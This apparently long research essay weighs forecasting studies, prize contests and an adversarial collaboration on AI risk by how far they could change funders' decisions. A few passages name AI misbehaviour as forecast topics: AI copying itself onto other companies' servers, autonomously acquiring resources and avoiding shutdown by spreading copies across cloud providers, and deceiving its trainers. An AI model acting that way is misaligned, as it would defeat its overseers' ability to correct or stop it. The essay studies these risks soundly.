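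Short timelines also create a timing problem, because the experts found questions about distant events the most informative. Questions with later dates scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. Three weeks of hard work cannot establish for certain whether an event will happen by 2050. If transformative AI arrives within five years, most of the answers the experts would value most highly will come too late to affect decisions.

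There is still a good argument for measuring beliefs. A government's estimate of AI risk may affect hundreds of decisions, including some nobody has thought of yet, and working out the payoffs of each one would be hopeless. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend starting from an outcome that matters to present policy, which would narrow the gap between changing a forecast and changing a decision. Extinction by 2100 is too remote to help a funder choose between most of this year's options. If the funder asks instead which of two programmes will achieve more by 2028, a finding that greatly changes the forecast is much more likely to change the grant.

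### A test to apply before starting

A researcher can check for this gap before doing any work, by writing down four things with the person who would use the answer:

- the decision
- the person who will make it
- the date by which they must make it
- the choice that would follow from each possible result

In the institute's process, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, researchers write questions, collect forecasts, estimate which policies would reduce the risk, and finally ask policymakers whether the results are useful. The policymakers' feedback improves the next round of questions, but if timelines are short, there may not be time for one.

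The test is close to an established method for valuing data from Earth-observing satellites, which Kuwayama and Aldy (2022) explain in *Value of Science 203*. Scientists using the method must identify what a decision-maker does, and what happens as a result, with and without the new information. Kuwayama and Aldy's main example looked back at information that people already had, whereas a researcher applying the test makes the comparison in advance.

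Suppose a foundation wants to study the question about AI taking away basic freedoms, which scored well with both groups. As written, the question fails the test because the answer may not come until the end of 2030 and nobody has said what they would do with it. After an hour's discussion, the foundation identifies a related decision. On 15 March its programme director will give $2 million either to legal aid for people whose benefits an AI system has stopped or to technical audits of those systems. She thinks legal aid is the better choice if most benefit agencies give people no way to appeal to a human official. A researcher could survey 20 agencies in four weeks. The director writes down that she will fund legal aid if fewer than ten of them offer such an appeal, and audits otherwise.

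The answer to the new question can change where $2 million goes, and it will arrive in time, although the question is much narrower than the old one and the answer would barely affect anyone's forecast of extinction. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the director to keep her favourite option by deciding afterwards that nine agencies are close enough to ten. If she can't name any result that would change her choice, the researcher has learned in an hour that uptake is likely to be close to zero.

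A director can write a rule sincerely and still ignore it later, and sometimes she should. For example, the survey might find that most agencies offer an appeal but take two years to hear it. Following the rule would then mean funding audits when legal aid was the better choice. To allow for such surprises, she can let herself depart from the rule if she explains why in writing.

The test also favours decisions that are already on someone's agenda. In 2026, there might be no official responsible for deciding how governments should respond to an AI system that copies itself onto other companies' servers, and so no date for the decision. Rejecting the question for that reason could be a serious mistake. The researcher can instead name the office most likely to get the job and ask what its staff would need to know in their first week.

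## Which strategic questions could redirect large budgets?

The survey of benefit agencies would determine where $2 million goes. Other questions affect a funder's whole budget, and researchers can study them with published data and a simple model. For a foundation that funds AI safety work, which timelines to plan for seems to be among the most important questions, because the answer affects how fast it should spend its money. If AGI arrives in 2028, any money the foundation hasn't spent by then may come too late to help. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the foundation has spent everything by 2028, it will have nothing left for the seventeen years in between.

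### What better timelines are worth to a funder

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a tool that takes a set of timelines and finds the spending schedule that maximizes the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later years. The tool treats all the money for reducing AI risk as belonging to one funder. Each year the funder can spend money on research or on getting ideas for reducing risk put into practice, and it invests the rest. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%.

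Two months later Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate what it is worth to have the right timelines. He took a short-timelines model with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039, and found the best schedule for each. He then worked out how well each schedule would do if the other model were correct. These are the discounted probabilities of success in his middle case, where AGI would have had a 10% chance of going well if it had arrived at once:

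| | Short timelines are correct | Medium timelines are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Funder follows the short schedule | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Funder follows the medium schedule | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder that is wrongly sure of medium timelines gets 0.178, but would get 0.213 if it learned the truth and changed its spending schedule, a gain of 20%. A funder that is wrongly sure of short timelines can go from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. Cook's summary roughly reverses these gains, giving 40% for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium. The summary is probably mistaken, because Cook also finds in the rest of his analysis that funders who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. They probably gain more because the short schedule leaves little money for later decades, whereas the medium schedule still spends something early. In a second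 version of the model, which replaces money with a team's skills and staff, the gains are 18% for the funder wrongly sure of medium timelines and 45% for the one wrongly sure of short timelines.

A funder makes these gains only if it turns out to have been wrong. Before the study, it has to multiply the gain by the chance that it is wrong. A funder that puts 95% on short timelines sees a 5% chance of gaining 0.045, which is worth about 0.002, or 1% of what it already expects. A funder that puts 50% on short timelines has more reason to pay for an answer. The better of its two schedules would give it 0.175 on average, and perfect information would raise this to about 0.193, or 10% more. The 10% is an overestimate, because a real funder can also adopt a compromise between the two schedules.

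Realistically, a desk study on when AGI will arrive will move a funder's probability of short timelines a little rather than provide perfect information, and Cook found that a change of less than 10 percentage points is worth almost nothing. By the figures in the table, a funder that moves from 50% to 60% on short timelines should switch from the medium schedule to the short one, but switching adds only 0.003, or less than 2%, because the two schedules are nearly tied at that point.

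For many donors in 2022, the answer would not have changed the choice. Cook thought the field was spending far less than it would under the best schedule, even on medium timelines, so a donor who could only raise or lower total spending should have raised it in either case.

The numbers are now out of date. The short model put a quarter of its probability on AGI by 2025, and the medium model came from a Metaculus forecast whose date has since moved about nine years earlier. Cook described the other parameters as his own guesses. Assuming a single funder is also a strong assumption, because when several foundations fund the same field, the best schedule for each depends on what the others do. But the low value of small shifts doesn't depend much on the dates, and should hold wherever the best plan changes gradually with the probabilities.

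### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

A funder needs to know how likely each timeline is and how much good its money would do in each. The second question has had far less attention, according to Delaney in *What timelines to act on*. The most detailed attempt to answer it is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They define leverage as the expected impact of an effort if a particular timeline turns out to be correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

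They compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Governments have hardly adopted AI and have signed no binding treaty on it. People who work on AI safety are fairly rich, thanks to investments in AI companies, but have no time to spend most of the money.
- **End of 2035.** The leader is probably still American, but it may be a company that nobody watches today, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.
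- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, which may allow time to put large numbers of human-level AI workers onto safety problems.

MacAskill and Taylor then separate two goals. Someone can try to stop AI systems from taking over, or can try to improve the future that follows if they don't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of each kind of work is a product:

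Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

Trajectory impact = improvement in that value × probability of no takeover

People who argue for short timelines usually consider only how much they could reduce the risk. In the formula for takeover impact, the benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the world would be afterward. Preventing a takeover in 2027 does less good if a handful of people would then control the world anyway.

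| Goal | Resource | Timelines with the most leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI takeover | Experienced people who can start now | Short end of 2–10 years |
| Prevent AI takeover | Money | Long end of 2–10 years |
| Improve a future without takeover | Not separated | More than 10 years |

Whether money or labour is scarcer depends on the timeline. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, a researcher who already understands the problem can be useful immediately, but a foundation with billions of dollars won't find enough good projects to fund. With more time, new organisations can grow and train staff, and a foundation may be able to pay for an unlimited number of AI workers. Longer timelines also offer more trajectory impact, mainly because takeover seems less likely on them, so an improvement is more likely to last. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether the improvements would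 be larger or smaller.

To compare the value of a future without takeover on each date, they each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together:

| Probability of | Taylor (2027 / 2035 / 2045) | MacAskill (2027 / 2035 / 2045) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
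| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures when people reflect and bargain | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Product** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |

(Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the ranking.) Her product for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 points there on her numbers, or 1.5 on his. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can achieve this larger reduction in the 2027 scenario, but are less convinced that funders can.

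Taylor thinks the future is worth four or five times as much as MacAskill does, but this hardly affects the advice, which depends only on the ratio between dates. That ratio is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on the probabilities in the third and fourth rows. If those were the same for 2027 as for 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% on Taylor's estimates and 6% on MacAskill's, and almost anyone with a slight edge in work on short timelines should then focus on them. The evidence is also weakest for those two rows. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unconfident about the fourth.

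They began by expecting longer timelines to give a better future, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing chance of leading mattered. They now think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise repeated on another day, could easily rank short timelines best. They regard the multiplication itself as their main contribution.

### The case for acting on short timelines

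Delaney, by contrast, slightly favors concentrating on short timelines, and he gives four reasons. Fewer people are doing this work, and its targets are easier to identify. *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post about the master's degree, gives the same two reasons for the extra leverage of early work. It is also easier to start with short timelines and change course later than to do the reverse. Finally, for people who think AI will probably not cause a catastrophe, most of the danger they do see may come from AI arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready.

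Delaney points out that the last argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may expect humanity to survive only if timelines are long, and so may do the most good by preparing for that case. Two funders with identical timelines could therefore disagree about which case to prepare for because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 95%. His more practical reasons for planning on longer timelines are that many people in the field are young and will be more influential in ten years, that some projects, such as international agreements, need many steps in sequence, and that a later American government may be more willing to regulate. He also accepts that longer preparation might produce a better future, though MacAskill and Taylor's worry about China counts against this.

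Delaney finds it hard to say how these reasons balance, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance of arrival. The rule is usable but gives different people very different dates. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo with a 27% chance of AI that matches top human experts by 2028, so Kokotajlo would plan for about then. Ord himself put about a 20% chance on transformative AI within five years and had a median of 2038, so his 30th percentile falls somewhere in the 2030s. A foundation that adopts the rule still has to choose between their forecasts, and it will spend its money several years later if it trusts Ord.

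Ord would prefer the field as a whole to hold a portfolio. He recommends giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, as insurance, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone well beyond that and be betting on early arrival. His example is a book that needs about five years to have an effect. On his timelines there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives before then, which reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. The best alternative may well be worth much less than the remaining four-fifths. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord, thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He puts 25% on fully automated AI research within two and a half years, and argues that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines adapts less well to an early arrival. If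 he is right about this, a foundation loses little by expecting AI too early. Cook's model points to a larger loss, because money spent early can't be spent later.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders have offered money to anyone who could show that their views about AI were wrong. The Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened its contest in September 2022 with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million. Beckstead, who announced it, wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He published the probabilities that entrants had to move:

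| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The $1.5 million prizes were for moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. An essay that changed no estimate could still win $200,000 if the fund considered it the new standard reference or the standard critique. A panel of superforecasters would review some of the entries and could award some prizes the fund had withheld, in case the fund's staff were unwilling to admit a mistake. Beckstead explained that the fund paid most for large changes because they would have much clearer consequences for its work, which fits Cook's result about small changes.

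The contest never reached its December deadline because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Some essays were published before or after the collapse. AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists several, including Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI. But the hundreds of millions of dollars they might have redirected no longer existed.

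Open Philanthropy (2023), another large funder of AI safety work and now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. Essays had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that loss of control over AGI causes an existential catastrophe, assuming AGI by 2070. Judges gave two-thirds of the marks for changing their beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts.

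*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning entries from 135 submissions. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. Two prizes of $37,500 went to David Wheaton, who estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems deceive their trainers by default, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events. Two prizes of $25,000 went to Michael Cohen, for an entry on the safety of AI that imitates people, and to Alex Bates, for one on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk.

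Most of the winners were sceptics, so readers wondered whether the funder had become less worried about AI. Schukraft replied under the announcement that Open Philanthropy had no single view and that he wouldn't describe the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their own position, and they sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed any judge's estimate, and how. Schukraft's announcement doesn't answer that, and it mentions no grant made, cancelled or changed because of an entry, though staff may have acted on an essay privately.

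I think the judges' starting estimates are more revealing than the prizes. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an essay that moved its own estimate to either end of that range. Their estimates for catastrophe ranged from about 5% to 50%, beyond both of the Future Fund's thresholds. The judges worked at the same organisation and could draw on years of its published AI research, but they still had not converged, so it would be surprising if a 5,000-word essay had made them do so.

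The contest may still have been worth the money. For a funder with $100 million to allocate, $225,000 is less than a quarter of 1%, so even a small chance of finding a serious error could justify it. The bigger drawback was the time it took from entrants. If each of the 135 submissions took two weeks, together they took about five years of work, much of it by people who might otherwise have been doing AI safety research.

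Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The tournament took five months and collected new forecasts from many people, which no essayist could do alone.

### What a few months of analysis can settle

Ord thinks that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to go away until it is already happening. The record of these efforts mostly supports him. Contestants in 2022 and 2023 argued over whether AGI would arrive by 2043, and their successors are still arguing. Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's new measurement inside Anthropic. Desk analysis can draw out what existing evidence implies, but many clever people have already examined the evidence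 on timelines.

Analysis is better at working out what follows from being uncertain. A funder that reads Cook can stop paying for small refinements to its timelines. MacAskill and Taylor give it a reason to plan separately for its staff and its endowment, which it can do without knowing when AGI will come. Working on their note also made them realize they had underrated the chance that China leads. Each of these analyses improves a funder's thinking and took a small team at most. The funder learns which quantities matter, but it still has to guess their values.

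One missing quantity is how much of the field's effort currently goes towards each timeline. Delaney suggests that somebody analyse this, and Ord admits that he can't tell whether the field is over-investing in early-arrival scenarios because the full portfolio is hard to see. *Timelines to what?* puts 44% of the leverage-weighted importance before 2029, but its author isn't sure that the field's current allocation is far from that. In about a month, an analyst could probably sort the last two years of grants from the main AI safety funders by when each project is meant to produce results. If a funder accepts 44% as a rough target and the analyst finds that 70% of the money is already aimed at the years before 2029, the funder's next grant should go to slower work. If the figure is 20%, it should go to work that produces results immediately.

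## Can people who disagree about AI risk find out why?

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree, whereas entrants in essay contests such as Open Philanthropy's argue separately for their own conclusions. Before seeing any results, the collaborators agree on the questions or tests, and on which findings should move each of them towards the other's view. A neutral third party often mediates. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who later used it on a dispute about his own work.

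### A dispute about money and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that everyday happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. In his data, every doubling of income went with about the same increase in happiness.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then looked for an explanation together, with Barbara Mellers as the third party. According to van Baar's *Data dispatch #5*, they first agreed to reanalyse Killingsworth's data, because he had far more of it and had asked people how they felt at that moment, which seemed the most reliable method. Their hypothesis came from a flaw in the older questionnaire. People could get the top score without being as happy as a person can be, so the scores didn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones. If the questionnaire measured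 differences well only among unhappy people, the plateau might exist only among them.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that happiness plateaued only among the least happy 20%, at an income of about $100,000. It rose steadily with income for people in the middle, and for the happiest group it rose faster above $100,000. Killingsworth and colleagues add that Deaton, who reported the 2010 finding with Kahneman, took no part and that readers should not assume he endorses the conclusions, so the collaboration settled the matter only for Kahneman.

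For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, partly because agreeing on methods took so long, but most also thought the research was better for it. They rarely gave up their original theory, though they often learned more about when each side's theory holds. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody from an abandoned collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

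Unlike people arguing about extinction, Kahneman and Killingsworth also had existing data that could answer their question and that they both trusted.

### The tournament that came first

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

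Some critics blamed the format. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these criticisms were right, longer discussions with better-informed opponents should have brought the groups closer together.

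### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute tested this in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and argued well for their estimates. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Their opponents were 11 concerned participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers expected each concerned participant to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of these participants.

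The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind, a UK government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas, and the staff turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

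| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
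| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe moved only slightly closer, and little of the movement was due to the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said their reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates, not counting one who only corrected a typing error, and four lowered them. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

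The groups also seem to have understood each other. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave much the same case for low risk as the sceptics did: many things would all have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the argument for danger rests on theory with little evidence. The sceptics could explain why it may be hard to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and why competition may make developers careless. But a person can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other group had misread them.

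Both groups expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. They generally assumed that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

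### The best shared crux

For each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question should narrow the gap between the two people. (The crux score described earlier measures the change in one person's uncertainty.) The best question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Two versions of this question were the best crux for 49 pairs, and the next-best question was the best for only seven.

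For the pair with the median result, a sceptic under the alias Blake and a concerned participant under the alias Yael, the estimates were:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

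To weight the last two gaps, the researchers needed one probability for the pair. They converted 15% and 31.5% to odds, took the geometric mean, and converted the result back to a probability:

√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) ≈ 0.285, and 0.285/1.285 ≈ 22.2%

They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, which is 5.35% smaller than before. (A simple weighted average of the two gaps comes to about 21.7. The difference probably arises because the researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

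Blake's view barely changes in either case, so nearly all the change in the gap would come from Yael. If METR doesn't find the abilities, Yael becomes less worried and the gap narrows. If METR does find them, Yael becomes more worried and the gap widens by more than 7 points.

Yael gives METR a 31.5% chance of finding the abilities. With that probability, the two possible gaps average 22.7 points, the same as the pair's starting gap, so she shouldn't expect the gap to narrow. This is true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected her estimate to fall on average should already have lowered it. The expected narrowing therefore comes from using a lower probability than Yael's, and it will happen on average only if hers is too high.

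The answers to other questions would probably widen the disagreement. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue intended goals, would, by 2030, halve their estimates of the risk. A concerned participant under the alias Riley would lower their estimate from 30% to 15% if the researchers did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't, while the sceptic in the median pair for this question wouldn't change their estimate either way. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

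Several popular topics were not cruxes for the median person in either group. These included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans.

### A failure or a cheap answer?

The experiment did not produce agreement. The medians were 24.9 points apart at the start and 19.9 at the end, and events outside the project caused at least part of that change.

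Rosenberg and colleagues also conclude that most of the dispute doesn't depend on the events before 2030 that they examined. If this is right, a foundation shouldn't postpone a decision in the hope that the next few years will show which group to believe. It can look for grants that make sense on both views, or decide now whose judgment to trust. The study also took fairly little work. If everyone had worked their group's median hours, the 22 participants would have spent about 1,220 hours in total, or seven months of full-time work for one person. That excludes staff time, though some of the staff's work may become easier to automate. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help opposing scientists with an unrelated dispute.

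The experiment shows only that no single question they tested would be likely to close much of the gap. Nobody estimated the risk given several answers at once, and five surprising events might change a person's mind much more than one. There may also be better questions that the participants didn't think of. The sceptics' expected changes would also have been small whatever questions the researchers chose, because their starting estimates were so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

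The expected change in someone's estimate can be small even when one possible result would change it a lot. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but the same person gave that result only a 1% chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the two groups will agree by 2030. It is more useful for deciding which studies to skip. For example, someone who hoped to change either group's mind about extinction would have had little reason to spend months forecasting US growth.

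### Disputes about the definitions

The experiment defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people are alive. A future in which AI permanently rules a billion people wouldn't count. Someone who fears that outcome more than extinction could give a low estimate and still be very worried. The participant who moved probability from catastrophe to takeover lowered an estimate in this way.

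Using a broader definition of catastrophe reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates but widens the gap in percentage points. The median concerned participant's final estimate of existential catastrophe was over 160 times the median sceptic's. For extinction and other severe harms before 2100, including a halved population or very low well-being, it was less than five times as high, but the gap was about 27 percentage points instead of 20. Over 1,000 years, the gap shrinks to 10 points. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this longer view, on which even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. This agreement is notable but of limited use to a funder deciding what to do before 2030.

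The question about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future is also ambiguous. People might hand most decisions to AI advisers that faithfully represent them, or gradually merge with machines, and it is unclear whether either would count as replacement. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same future but give dates centuries apart because only one of them counts it. Some participants didn't consider replacement a bad outcome.

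Even the best crux has this problem. An AI system might avoid shutdown by renting space from several cloud companies, so that other copies survive when someone deletes one. Breaking into secured computer clusters and hiding there would be much harder. One concerned participant said the forecast "varies massively" depending on what counts as resisting shutdown. If METR found only the easier ability, the groups might disagree about whether the event they had agreed to watch for had happened.

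*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to expressing AI risk as a single probability. Its example is a die with stars on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and choosing a single number in that range hides how little anyone knows about the die. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance and recommends other mathematical methods, which use terms such as "belief" and "plausibility".

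Ezra Karger, one of the experiment's authors, defends explicit forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts but seldom state the belief they start from. His point is compatible with CSET's, because a forecaster could state a range as openly as a single number. The range would give a decision-maker more information, though it would be harder to score afterwards.

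### Who has been right so far?

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The groups had given these probabilities to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
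| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters underestimated progress even more than the experts did. This fits Todd's findings, but there are only four results, all about tests of similar systems. In climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts did so by more. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

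Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute found no significant link between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks. An expert who was right about the Olympiad may be better at predicting next year's models, but these results don't show that the expert is also better at judging the risk of extinction.

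More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%. A clear result would again be more informative about the pace of AI than about its dangers.

### Economists and the effects of AI

A dispute about the economy shows the same split between pace and consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

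The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, the experts expected annual growth of about 4% and a fall in the share of adults who have or seek a job from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI. These changes would be large but not unprecedented.

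Karger and colleagues then split the experts' disagreement into a part due to different views of how fast AI will progress and a larger part due to different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. For example, suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 20% chance and expects 3%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 3.2% and 2.2%. If the second economist accepted the first one's 30%, the gap would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.9. If she accepted the 6% instead, it would shrink to 0.4.

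The 2023 experiment produced a similar result when participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. They also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would suggest more danger, eight thought it would suggest less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as proof that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

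The groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed want different policies. Experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. A government with a month to study these options would probably learn more by examining how employers and workers respond to current AI than by commissioning another forecast of when AGI will arrive. The answer would still be uncertain, because much more capable systems may have different effects.

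## Can a quick experiment settle a contested claim about AI?

A government can run an experiment to find out how current AI affects people's work. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Some of these studies test whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. Others test the claim that AI tools make software developers much faster.

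This claim matters for forecasts because researchers at AI companies spend much of their time writing code. If AI lets them write it faster, they may build better AI sooner, which would speed up their coding again. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, uses a simple formula to get from code to research:

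U = M^β

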